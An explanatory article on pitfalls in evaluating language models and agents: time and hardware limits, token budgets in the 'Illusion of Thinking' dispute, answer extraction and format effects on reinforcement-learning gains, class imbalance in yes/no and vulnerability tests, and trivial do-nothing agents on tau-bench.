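Some apparent scaffold effects are differences in speed. Buchanan and colleagues compared Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Terminus-2, a basic scaffold from the makers of Terminal-Bench. Under the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. With Terminus-2, the models could do most of the same work but needed more time.

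Across the agents in the study, more than half of failed attempts on this benchmark ended because time ran out. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI, although each ran a different set of models. As the time limit grew, small open models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved many more tasks but levelled off well below the stronger models.

Whether a slow success should count depends on the claim the score is meant to support. A company that needs an answer in ten minutes cares about the score under that time limit. Someone asking whether a model could carry out an attack should care more about its score with plenty of time, because an attacker may be able to wait.

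Memory and processing power have a smaller but measurable effect. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six hardware limits, listed in gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026). The strictest held each task to its specified resources, without allowing even brief spikes above them. Four others allowed 1.5, 2, 3 or 5 times as much, and the last had no limit. The score rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to the unlimited one, more than chance would readily explain. Learn Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* notes that such differences can exceed the margins between leading models.

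Those 6 points have two sources. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) explains that extra resources, up to about three times the specified amount, mainly prevented spurious failures, in which the test environment broke down through no fault of the agent. Beyond that, agents began to solve problems they couldn't solve before. Removing the spurious failures corrects the measurement, but the more generous allowances change the task, since an agent with unlimited memory can use methods that would crash a smaller machine.

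Benchmark developers have started to account for this when they set resource limits. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench first ran its tasks with ample headroom, then chose limits that would not affect the final scores. Agents hit fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are model refusals and replies that exceed the output token limit.

### Token limits and "The Illusion of Thinking"

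A limit on output tokens was central to a public dispute in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. On four kinds of puzzle, the models did well at small sizes but had a "complete accuracy collapse" as the puzzles grew. They also began to reason less as they neared this collapse, although most of their token budget was unused. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

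Much of the argument was about the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had up to 64,000 tokens per reply. Most of the models failed nearly every attempt once the puzzle had eight or nine disks.

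Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, objected that the puzzles demanded more output than the models could give. At his estimate of 10 tokens per move, the final answer alone needs this much room:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Fits in 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,230 | Yes |
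| 12 | 4,095 | about 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 327,670 | No |

The objection is right for 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from their revised paper. It may also be right for 12 disks, because the prompt asked for the complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer, and two copies would exceed the limit if the reasoning counts towards it. But the answer for eight disks uses only 4% of the limit.

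Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and argued that the models were choosing to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If that were the usual cause, the models' answers would be correct up to the point where they broke off. But Shojaee and colleagues report that the models made wrong moves early in the list. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023.

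Lawsen also objected, correctly, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot all cross. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and marked every attempt as a failure. They removed the unsolvable puzzles from the revised paper but replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

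Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all of them succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials. The result suggests the models knew the method, a standard programming exercise, but knowing a method is different from carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point as before. The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called his reply a joke full of errors, but its point about the impossible puzzles was correct.

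Later experiments removed the disputed conditions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) kept replies short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks, mostly moving disks back and forth without end. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) kept the single long reply, but allowed 30,000 tokens and confirmed that no replies were cut off.

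On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. Those puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because the boat held four and a simple routine works for any number of pairs: two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and so on. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the models in the Apple study, so its successes don't show that those models' failures with three pairs were a fault of the test.

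The reported collapse on River Crossing beyond five pairs was therefore an evaluation artifact, as were any failures on Hanoi puzzles whose solutions were too long for the token budget. The failures at around eight disks were real errors, but they were made by 2025 models that had to write out every move without running code, and any claim about them should state those conditions.

### What to record before comparing two scores

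Some recent benchmarks publish most of the details that such a comparison needs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs run faster, gives the processor model, the four or eight cores and 4 to 32 GiB of memory for each task, the eight-hour limit, and the number of runs, which is one per agent and task. It also explains that an agent that runs out of memory still has its last submission scored. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents as they operate a computer, records the hardware, settings and random seeds of every evaluation along with its scores. For most comparisons, the record of each run should include the following:

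| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Questions | Benchmark version, date of the run, which tasks the evaluator ran, and which ones they left out and why |
| Model | Exact version, host, programming interface, and the model that answered each prompt |
| Reasoning | The effort setting requested, and the tokens used as a check that it took effect |
| Scaffold | Name, version, prompts and tools |
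| Limits | Tokens per reply and per attempt, time per task, and how an attempt that hits a limit counts |
| Hardware | Processors, guaranteed and maximum memory, and network access |
| Attempts and scoring | Number of attempts and how they combine, grader version, manual corrections, and how refusals and technical errors count |

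## Check how answers are extracted from the output

Two runs can match on all of these settings and still give misleading scores, because the harness has to extract each answer from the output before grading it. If one model puts its answers where the extractor looks and another puts them elsewhere, their scores will differ even if the answers are equally good.

### Four ways to find an answer

The simplest extractor takes the first character of the reply. This works when the prompt asks for only a letter but fails when it asks for written reasoning, as happened with the five small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested. Their phrase search was one of two fixes. For the other, they added "Final answer:" to the end of each stored reply and had the model generate one more letter, restricted to A, B, C or D. The table compares the results with each model's average on the same benchmark,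 ARC-Challenge, under four prompts that didn't ask for reasoning.

| Model | Mean of the other four prompts | First character | Phrase search | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

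Changing only the evaluator raised mean accuracy by 61 points with the phrase search and 67 points with the forced letter. The first-character rule had also distorted the ranking of models. Gemma-3-4B came last under the other prompts but first under the one that asked for reasoning. The phrase search still made errors when Qwen-2.5-7B repeated itself until it hit the 256-token limit, which sometimes happened and lowered that model's score by nearly 19 points. The forced letter can instead score a model too high, because it credits lucky guesses when the model never reached a conclusion.

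The first token is an even worse guide for base models, which have had only pre-training and continue a text in a plausible way. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that continued a question with the wrong option, "C", and then explained why C is wrong, as a textbook might. An extractor that stopped at "C" would have recorded a mistake in reasoning.

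Pattern matching searches the whole reply for a set phrase. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 open models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and their choice, then counted the replies in which a search found no such ending. These are the failure rates for some of the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
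|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6% | 69.9% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3 3B | 8.1% | 47.4% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.3% | 17.4% | 51.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0% | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

OLMo-3 32B could follow the answer format, since it almost always did so on ARC-Challenge. But it failed to follow the format on half of the much harder GPQA questions, perhaps because the 2,048-token limit cut off its longer reasoning. On free-form mathematics, parsing failures lowered the accuracy of Llama-3 70B by 29 points and that of Llama-3 8B by less than one point, which hid much of the larger model's advantage.

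A low rate of parsing failures doesn't show that the extractor works correctly. Parsing failures lowered Qwen-3 32B's score on multiple-choice questions by only half a point, yet the score was 23.8 points too low. The extractor found text after "Final answer:" in nearly every reply, but that text often didn't match the answer key exactly.

A third method requires the model to put its answer in a box or tag. In mathematics this is usually \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around the final answer. This method is precise when the model uses the box, but it misses any answer the model states in ordinary text.

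The last option is to have a language model read the reply and report the answer. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) used GPT-4o this way and measured its extraction accuracy at 98–99%. A model can handle unanticipated wordings, but it costs more than a fixed rule and its mistakes are harder to predict. It might also solve the question itself and report its own answer instead of the one in the reply. Withholding the answer key and letting the model report that a reply contains no answer both reduce that risk.

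### Separating form from accuracy

The effect of form on a score is easy to calculate. Let b be the share of outputs in the expected form, a the accuracy among them, and c the share of the remaining outputs that the grader still marks right. Then

S = b × a + (1 − b) × c.

Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, split a score in this way for a model that handles English and eight Indian languages. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. Its score on MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 mathematics problems, rose by nearly 35 points.

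| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a boxed answer (b) | 55.2% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy among boxed answers (a) | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Credit for the other outputs (c) | 1.5% | 11.4% |
| Score (S) | 51.0% | 85.8% |

The increase in boxed answers contributes (0.916 − 0.552) × 0.911, or about 33 points. Better accuracy among boxed answers contributes 0.916 × (0.926 − 0.911), or about 1.4 points, and extra credit for outputs without a boxed answer adds 0.3 points. About 95% of the gain therefore came from the change in answer format.

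Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers, so they warn against concluding that the model's mathematical ability hardly changed. If those answers were right as often as the boxed ones before the training, the model's true accuracy was already about 91%, and it gained only a point or two. If nearly all of them were wrong, the whole gain of 35 points is real. Counting every unboxed answer first as wrong and then as right gives a range of 50% to 95% before the training and 85% to 93% after it. The ranges overlap, so we can't conclude from these figures that the model improved at all.

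Before the training, the model also scored 72.9% on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition. A model that good should solve far more than half of MATH, so many of its unboxed answers were probably right. Its AIME score rose by only 1.5 points after the training, which also suggests that most of the MATH gain came from a change in how the model formatted its answers.

The same training seemed to damage the model's reading of Indian languages. On XQuAD-Indic, where the answer is a phrase from a supplied passage, its F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct phrase) fell from 36.5 to 17.2. Answer extraction did not cause this drop, since a second scoring rule that tolerated surrounding prose changed the result by at most 0.24 points. The model had started replying in English, and the share of its answers in English rose from 8.7% before the training to 91.7% after. This is a real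 change in behaviour, and a serious one for people who don't read English, but the model may still have understood the passages.

The formula also works when a score falls. Rabern and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on two logic tasks, translating sentences into logical formulas and building counterexamples. The model's score on a third task, picking the conclusions that follow from some premises, dropped from 36.7% to 21.3%. The share of replies that settled on an answer fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those replies fell only from 37.7% to 35.0%. With c set to zero, form accounts for about 14 of the 15 points lost.

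No extractor could have recovered those points, because the other replies contained no answer. Many copied out the options or repeated the same steps without choosing an answer. The model's judgement may not have got worse, but people who used it would have got fewer answers.

### Tool calls written as prose

With agents, the harness may have to extract every step as well as the final answer. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) tested models on the same tasks in up to 41 languages. The instructions required models to write each step as the word "Action:", the name of a tool, and the tool's inputs in parentheses. A single search pattern then collected the steps.

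For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the search found no steps in 76.4% of attempts, and the model scored under 2%. The model had often named the right kind of action in an ordinary sentence, such as "We will use Translate." With two worked examples in the prompt, its measured accuracy rose 26-fold, but its accuracy among attempts that could be scored barely changed.

The missing steps can't fully explain the 26-fold rise. If 23.6% of attempts were scorable at first, then by the formula, making all of them scorable would raise the score at most 4.2-fold. For the score to rise 26-fold at constant accuracy, fewer than 4% of attempts could have been scorable at first. So many attempts with readable steps must have lacked a scorable final answer, unless the trial with worked examples used tasks on which the parser failed more often.

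The parser also made GPT-OSS-120B look better on a different measure. The study compared the steps a model took in different languages, and two empty records counted as a perfect match. Before the researchers excluded empty records, GPT-OSS-120B had the two highest consistency scores in the study. They recommend publishing the parser's failure rate beside every score and leaving a model unranked if that rate exceeds about 20%. This threshold is a generous rule of thumb, since a 20% failure rate can lower a model's measured accuracy by up to 20 points.

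### Reinforcement learning gains and their baselines

In 2025 a dispute over extraction and other test settings put several well-known results in doubt. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, had reported that the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under reinforcement learning even when the rewards were meaningless. Random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with about 29 points for rewarding correct answers. In the first version of the study, rewarding any reply that contained a boxed answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy by 16.4 points.

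Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined this and six other popular papers in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's official score or an independent reproduction. In most cases the paper's score was much lower, and several trained models scored below those reference scores for the untrained model. The essay suggests possible causes, including the required format, faulty parsing, sampling temperature and token limits.

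For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the baseline was 49% in *Spurious Rewards* and 64.3% in the independent reproduction. Subtracting the difference leaves much smaller gains:

| Reward | Reported gain | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | about 13.5 |
| Random | 21.4 points | about 6 |
| Any boxed answer | 16.4 points | about 1 |

Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the study, makes the same adjustment and puts the gain from the box reward at roughly zero.

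This subtraction assumes that the trained models' scores were right. A reader of the essay objected that a better test might have raised those scores by just as much, which would leave the gains intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should go through the same evaluation, but as far as they knew, nobody had released the trained models. The essay therefore showed that the evidence for the gains was weak, but couldn't show that the gains were false.

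The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that the findings held across several prompts. It also reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. That helps the critics at least as much as the team, because it nearly equals the gain from random rewards without any training. The later conference version keeps the main result and attributes it to a bias in the training algorithm, which can amplify habits that the model already had. (A rival explanation, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigates, is that Qwen had seen some of the test questions before.)

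The dispute lacked a set of outputs from both models, scored in the same way. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) provided this for a related claim, that reinforcement learning on mathematics also improves a model's answers in other subjects. Lyu took publicly released models from before and after such training, ran them on three general multiple-choice benchmarks, and scored the outputs with extractors copied from public code. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain with these extractors was 22.5 points. When Lyu scored the same outputs with an extractor that accepted a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text, the gain was 4.0 points, so the other 82% of the original gain was a change of format.

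In one example, the base model ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes credits the second and fails the first. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the measured effect of training on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, depended almost entirely on the extractor:

| Where the extractor looks | Change after training |
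|---|---|
| The last box only | +30.6 points |
| A box or an explicit statement in the text (Lyu's) | +9.8 points |
| A box, then any letter it can find in the text (Qwen2.5-Math's) | +1.0 point |
| A line that begins "Answer:" (OpenAI's simple-evals) | −1.8 points |

Lyu thinks even 9.8 is too high here. The base model often wrote its chosen option on its own line, and Qwen2.5-Math's extractor detected these answers while Lyu's missed them.

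Lyu wrote the extractor behind the 82%, so the result needed an independent check. Two language models read 2,720 of the replies without being told which model had written them, and a third settled their disagreements. By their readings, format accounted for 77% of the gain. When the prompt explicitly asked for a box, format still accounted for 79% of the gain under Lyu's extractor.

The result doesn't extend to every model. For a pair with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, the format share was about 2%, with a margin of error of nearly 20 points. The base model in that pair already boxed almost every answer when asked. Lyu also chose the prompts and generated new outputs, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published gain.

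It also does not settle the dispute over mathematics scores. On MATH-500 and the school-level benchmark GSM8K, Lyu's base models and trained models both boxed at least 96% of their readable answers, and extractors that accept only boxed answers showed almost no gain from formatting. If extraction made the 2025 baselines too low, the prompts must have led the untrained models to box far fewer answers. Otherwise, the explanation is among the other items on Chandak and colleagues' list.

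A gain from better-formatted answers can also be mistaken for an improvement in how a model computes. A system called Polar runs each question through a sequence of the model's layers chosen for that question, skipping some layers and repeating others. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gain from the component that picks the sequence and found that it came only from repairing the format of the answers. When they used a prompt that already fixed the format, the component's first choice for every model was the ordinary sequence.

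### When following the format should count

One argument for strict extraction is that following a format is also an ability, so a model that ignores clear instructions deserves a lower score. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that this ability is important, but argue that it shouldn't distort measurements of other things, such as knowledge or mathematical reasoning.

Whether a formatting error should count against a model depends on what the score will be used for. If a company wants to know how a model will work in software that accepts only one reply format, a badly formatted answer is a failure, as when GPT-4 wrapped its code in backquotes. Even then, the test is fair only if the prompt stated the format and the token limit left room for it. The simple-evals extractor searched for an "Answer:" line that Lyu's prompts didn't specify, so the scores of exactly 0% it gave trained models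 in most of the comparisons outside mathematics don't measure their ability to follow instructions.

Format should not count when the claim is about what a model knows or can work out. This matters most for dangerous abilities, since a person who wants help with an attack can read an answer that isn't in a box. An agent's failure to use the right tool syntax isn't much more reassuring than a missing box, because two worked examples were enough to make GPT-OSS-120B's work scorable. Evaluators can avoid most of the argument over format by publishing b and a separately, so that readers can use the one relevant to their question.

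### How to check an extractor

The first figure to get is the share of outputs in which the extractor found no answer, for each model and benchmark. If those outputs scored zero and the grader marked the others correctly, the model's accuracy lies between its score and its score plus that share. When these ranges overlap for two models, the scores aren't enough to tell which model is more accurate. Lyu points out that developers can measure this share on a base model before they start to train it.

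Next, someone should read a random sample of each model's extraction failures. If the answer is in an unexpected place, the extractor needs improving. If the reply breaks off, the token limit needs raising. If the reply never reaches an answer, the failure is the model's own. The sample also gives a rough correction to the score. For example, if the extractor found nothing in 30% of outputs, and 20 of 50 sampled failures contain a correct answer, the score is about 12 points too low. It also helps to read some of the successes, because an extractor can pick up the wrong text, as it did with the base model's "C".

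The third step is to rescore the same outputs with a second extractor, using identical rules for both models. Any output the extractor can't read should count as wrong and stay in the total, since dropping hard questions would inflate the score. The second extractor has to work differently from the first: two of Lyu's extractors agreed on the 30.6-point gain, but both looked only for the last box. Across all of Lyu's combinations of models, benchmarks and prompts, the highest and lowest gains from the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points.

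If the two extractors disagree, people need to label some outputs without knowing which model produced them. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had 11 people label 3,212 outputs to check the language model that supplied their reference verdicts, and the people's labels matched the model's verdicts 97.5% of the time. No person read the outputs in Lyu's study, which weakens its independent check.

The labels should give an error rate for each model, because an average across models can hide a bias. An extractor that is 98% accurate overall might be perfect on one model's outputs and 96% accurate on the other's, which could create a false gap of up to 4 points between their scores. With 200 labelled outputs per model, the extractor would make about eight mistakes on one model's outputs and none on the other's.

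## Check the balance of correct answers and the score of a trivial strategy

A score can mislead even when the extractor reads every answer correctly. If most of the correct answers on a test are "yes", a model that tends to answer "yes" will do well whether or not it can tell the cases apart. The 2023 prime number test was an extreme case because all 500 questions had the same answer. Milder imbalances are harder to notice, but it is easy to check for them by calculating what a strategy with no skill would score.

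### How the mix of answers affects the score

A yes-or-no question has four possible outcomes, which researchers set out in a confusion matrix:

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is yes | Hit | Miss |
| Correct answer is no | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of yes-cases that the model gets right. The correct rejection rate, R, is the share of no-cases that it gets right. If a share π of the questions have "yes" as the correct answer, then

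accuracy = πH + (1 − π)R.

So accuracy is a weighted average of two rates, and the choice of questions determines the weights. Balanced accuracy, (H + R)/2, weights the two rates equally.

Suppose a model has no skill and answers "yes" to 95% of questions, regardless of their content. Its hit rate is 95% and its correct rejection rate is 5%. After an update it answers "yes" only 5% of the time, so the two rates swap.

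| Correct answers on the test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes | 95% | 5% | −90 points |
| 90% yes, 10% no | 86% | 14% | −72 points |
| Half yes, half no | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% yes, 90% no | 14% | 86% | +72 points |

The same update looks like a large loss of ability on one test and a large gain on another. An uneven test is still usable if it is scored by balanced accuracy, which is 50% both times on the 90/10 test. But if that test has 100 questions, only ten of them are used to estimate R, and a test on which every correct answer is "yes" gives no estimate of R.

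The chance level (the score earned by guessing) also depends on the mix. On the 90/10 test, tossing a coin earns 50%, but always answering "yes" earns 90%, so a score of 88% is very little evidence of ability. On a four-option test where B is the right answer to 40% of the questions, always choosing B earns 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of favoring whichever answer is more common in the test, but it can still understate the skill of a model that strongly favors one answer. Suppose a model gives each case a suspicion score and answers "yes" above some threshold. The scores for yes-cases and no-cases form two bell curves, two standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between them, H and R are both 84%. If an update makes the model so cautious that it answers "yes" to only 1% of no-cases, H drops to 37% and balanced accuracy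 to 68%, even though the model separates the two kinds of case as well as before.

### The faux pas test

Both kinds of error occurred in one psychological test. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2023 with people on tests of understanding other minds. In the faux pas test, a character says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is no, as it is for the equivalent question in every other story in the test.

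Meta's LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model overall on the other tests, scored 100% in all but one of its 15 runs and beat the human participants. GPT-4 scored below the humans, and in nearly all its errors it replied that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right.

That version was just as one-sided, since the right answer was always "didn't know". So the researchers wrote three variants of each of six new stories. One suggested that the speaker didn't know, one was neutral, and one suggested that the speaker knew. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction across all three, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B answered "didn't know" more often for the stories suggesting that the speaker didn't know than for the neutral ones, but its answers didn't clearly differ between the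 neutral stories and those suggesting that the speaker knew.

The bias is clearer in the replies to another question, whether anyone in the story had said something they shouldn't have. The table treats "no" as the right answer for neutral stories, and about four in five people gave that answer. The balanced accuracy is calculated from the study's percentages.

| | Answered yes to faux pas stories | Answered no to neutral stories | Balanced accuracy |
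|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.6% | 80.7% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 84.5% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 28.9% | 64% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 0% | 50% |

All three models scored higher than people on the faux pas stories alone, but LLaMA2-70B scored at chance with the neutral stories included, because it always answered yes.

Strachan and colleagues conclude that LLaMA2-70B's superiority was illusory, "possibly" because of a bias towards attributing ignorance. The "possibly" is justified, because the model did use some of the information in the stories when answering the key question, so a fixed answer doesn't fully explain its results. The original test overrated LLaMA2-70B and underrated GPT-4, whose noncommittal answers were counted as failures.

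### Rare flaws in computer code

Tests of whether a model can spot security flaws have the opposite imbalance, since most code is harmless. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable) with the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Correct rejections don't appear in the formula, so a model that calls everything benign scores zero.

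In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called PrimeVul to replace older ones such as BigVul. They trained the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model on each dataset in turn. The last row is calculated from PrimeVul's test set, which has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 benign ones.

| Model | Test set | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
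| StarCoder2 trained on BigVul | BigVul | 96.20% | 68.26% |
| StarCoder2 trained on BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.09% | 3.09% |
| StarCoder2 trained on PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.02% | 18.05% |
| Always answer "benign" | PrimeVul | 97.32% | 0% |

Accuracy rose slightly from the first row to the second, while F1 fell by 65 points. The figures in the second row imply that the model found about 12 of the 695 vulnerable functions. The study trained five open models both ways and tested them on PrimeVul. All ten accuracies were below the 97.32% that a model would score by always answering "not vulnerable".

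The more realistic balance can't explain the whole fall in F1. StarCoder2's scores on BigVul imply that between 4% and 8% of the functions in that test were labelled vulnerable, against 2.7% in PrimeVul. If the model had kept the same hit rate and false alarm rate, the change in balance would have lowered its F1 to about 56% at worst.

Most of the fall must have other causes, and several things changed at once. In a manual check, only about a quarter of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels were correct, compared with around 90% for PrimeVul's labelling methods. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of functions in the training data, while PrimeVul has no such copies. PrimeVul's test code is also newer than its training code. Retraining on PrimeVul brought F1 back only to 18%. Ding and colleagues also gave errors on vulnerable functions more weight when training another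 model, UniXcoder, but it still missed around 90% of those functions at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

### Easy and hard negatives

A test with equal numbers of yes-cases and no-cases is still unfair if the no-cases are easy. Suppose a model can recognise only obvious no-cases and answers "yes" to everything else. If 80% of the no-cases are obvious, it gets all the yes-cases and 80% of the no-cases right, so its balanced accuracy is 90%. If none of the no-cases are obvious, its balanced accuracy is 50%.

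PrimeVul includes a set of hard negatives. For 564 vulnerable functions in the test set, it also has the version after a developer fixed the flaw, which shares at least 80% of its text with the original. A model that has learned what makes code unsafe should flag the first version and clear the second. These are the results for StarCoder2 after training on PrimeVul, converted from percentages into counts:

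| Verdict on the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 13 |
| Both called vulnerable | 46 |
| Both called benign | 498 |
| Both wrong | 7 |

The model flagged 59 of the vulnerable functions (10.5%) and 53 of the fixed ones (9.4%), so its balanced accuracy on the pairs was 50.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On the full test set, its accuracy and F1 imply a balanced accuracy of about 56% and a false alarm rate of 0.6%, about a fifteenth of the rate on the fixed functions. The model had probably learned which kinds of code tend to have flaws, which is useful but different from recognising a flaw. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* also used hard negatives, by leaving out composite numbers with small factors.

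Guessing at random on each function gets both functions in a pair right 25% of the time, and giving the same answer every time never does. StarCoder2 scored 2.3%, far below 25%, because it nearly always answered "benign". The better comparison is therefore between the 13 pairs it got right and the 7 in which it got both functions wrong.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) shows why a simple baseline is worth including. The best F1 score was 20.69%, from a fine-tuned UniXcoder. Random guessing scored about 4%, so the model had clearly learned something, but a classifier that used only basic measurements of the code reached 20.32%.

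Accuracy and F1 can still rank models in opposite orders. *SecCodePRM* (2026) tested open models on partial code from PrimeVul. A model it lists as QC3-30B had an accuracy of 88.55% and an F1 of 4.00%, while GPT-oss-120B had an accuracy of 64.29% and an F1 of 16.52%. On another dataset, QC3-30B reached 92.99% accuracy with an F1 of zero, which means that it caught essentially no flaws. (None of these results describe what the strongest agents of late 2026 can find when they are free to run and explore a program.)

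### Agents that do nothing

For an agent, the equivalent of always giving the same answer is taking no action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular benchmarks, including τ-bench, which tests agents as customer-service staff. Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that never does anything also passes these tasks.

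An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, which could look up bookings and talk to customers, scored 35% on the airline tasks. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA came with a score for anything like a trivial agent, a search engine.

These tasks make overall scores hard to interpret. Scores on *TAU-bench Airline*, the leaderboard that Liu examined, come in steps of 2%, which fits a test of 50 tasks. If 19 of the 50 are impossible, as in the original benchmark, the other 31 require the agent to act. The table shows how many of those 31 each model could have passed with a standard tool-calling scaffold.

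| Agent | Score | Possible result on the 31 tasks that require action |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini High | 56% | 9 to 28 passed (29–90%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | 3 to 22 passed (10–71%) |
| Do nothing | 38% | 0 passed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash High | 28% | 0 to 14 passed (0–45%) |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than an agent that does nothing, but it may well have been more useful to a customer. If a later version raised the score from 28% to 40%, it might be better at changing bookings, or it might just give up more readily.

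The impossible tasks are worth keeping because a real airline needs an agent that refuses improper requests, but the benchmark should also check for signs that the agent did the work. The audit team has released a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from reaching 38%, according to UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, checks statements about the conversation as well as the database. *PolicyGuide* (2026) gives readers the split they need by sorting its tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must act.

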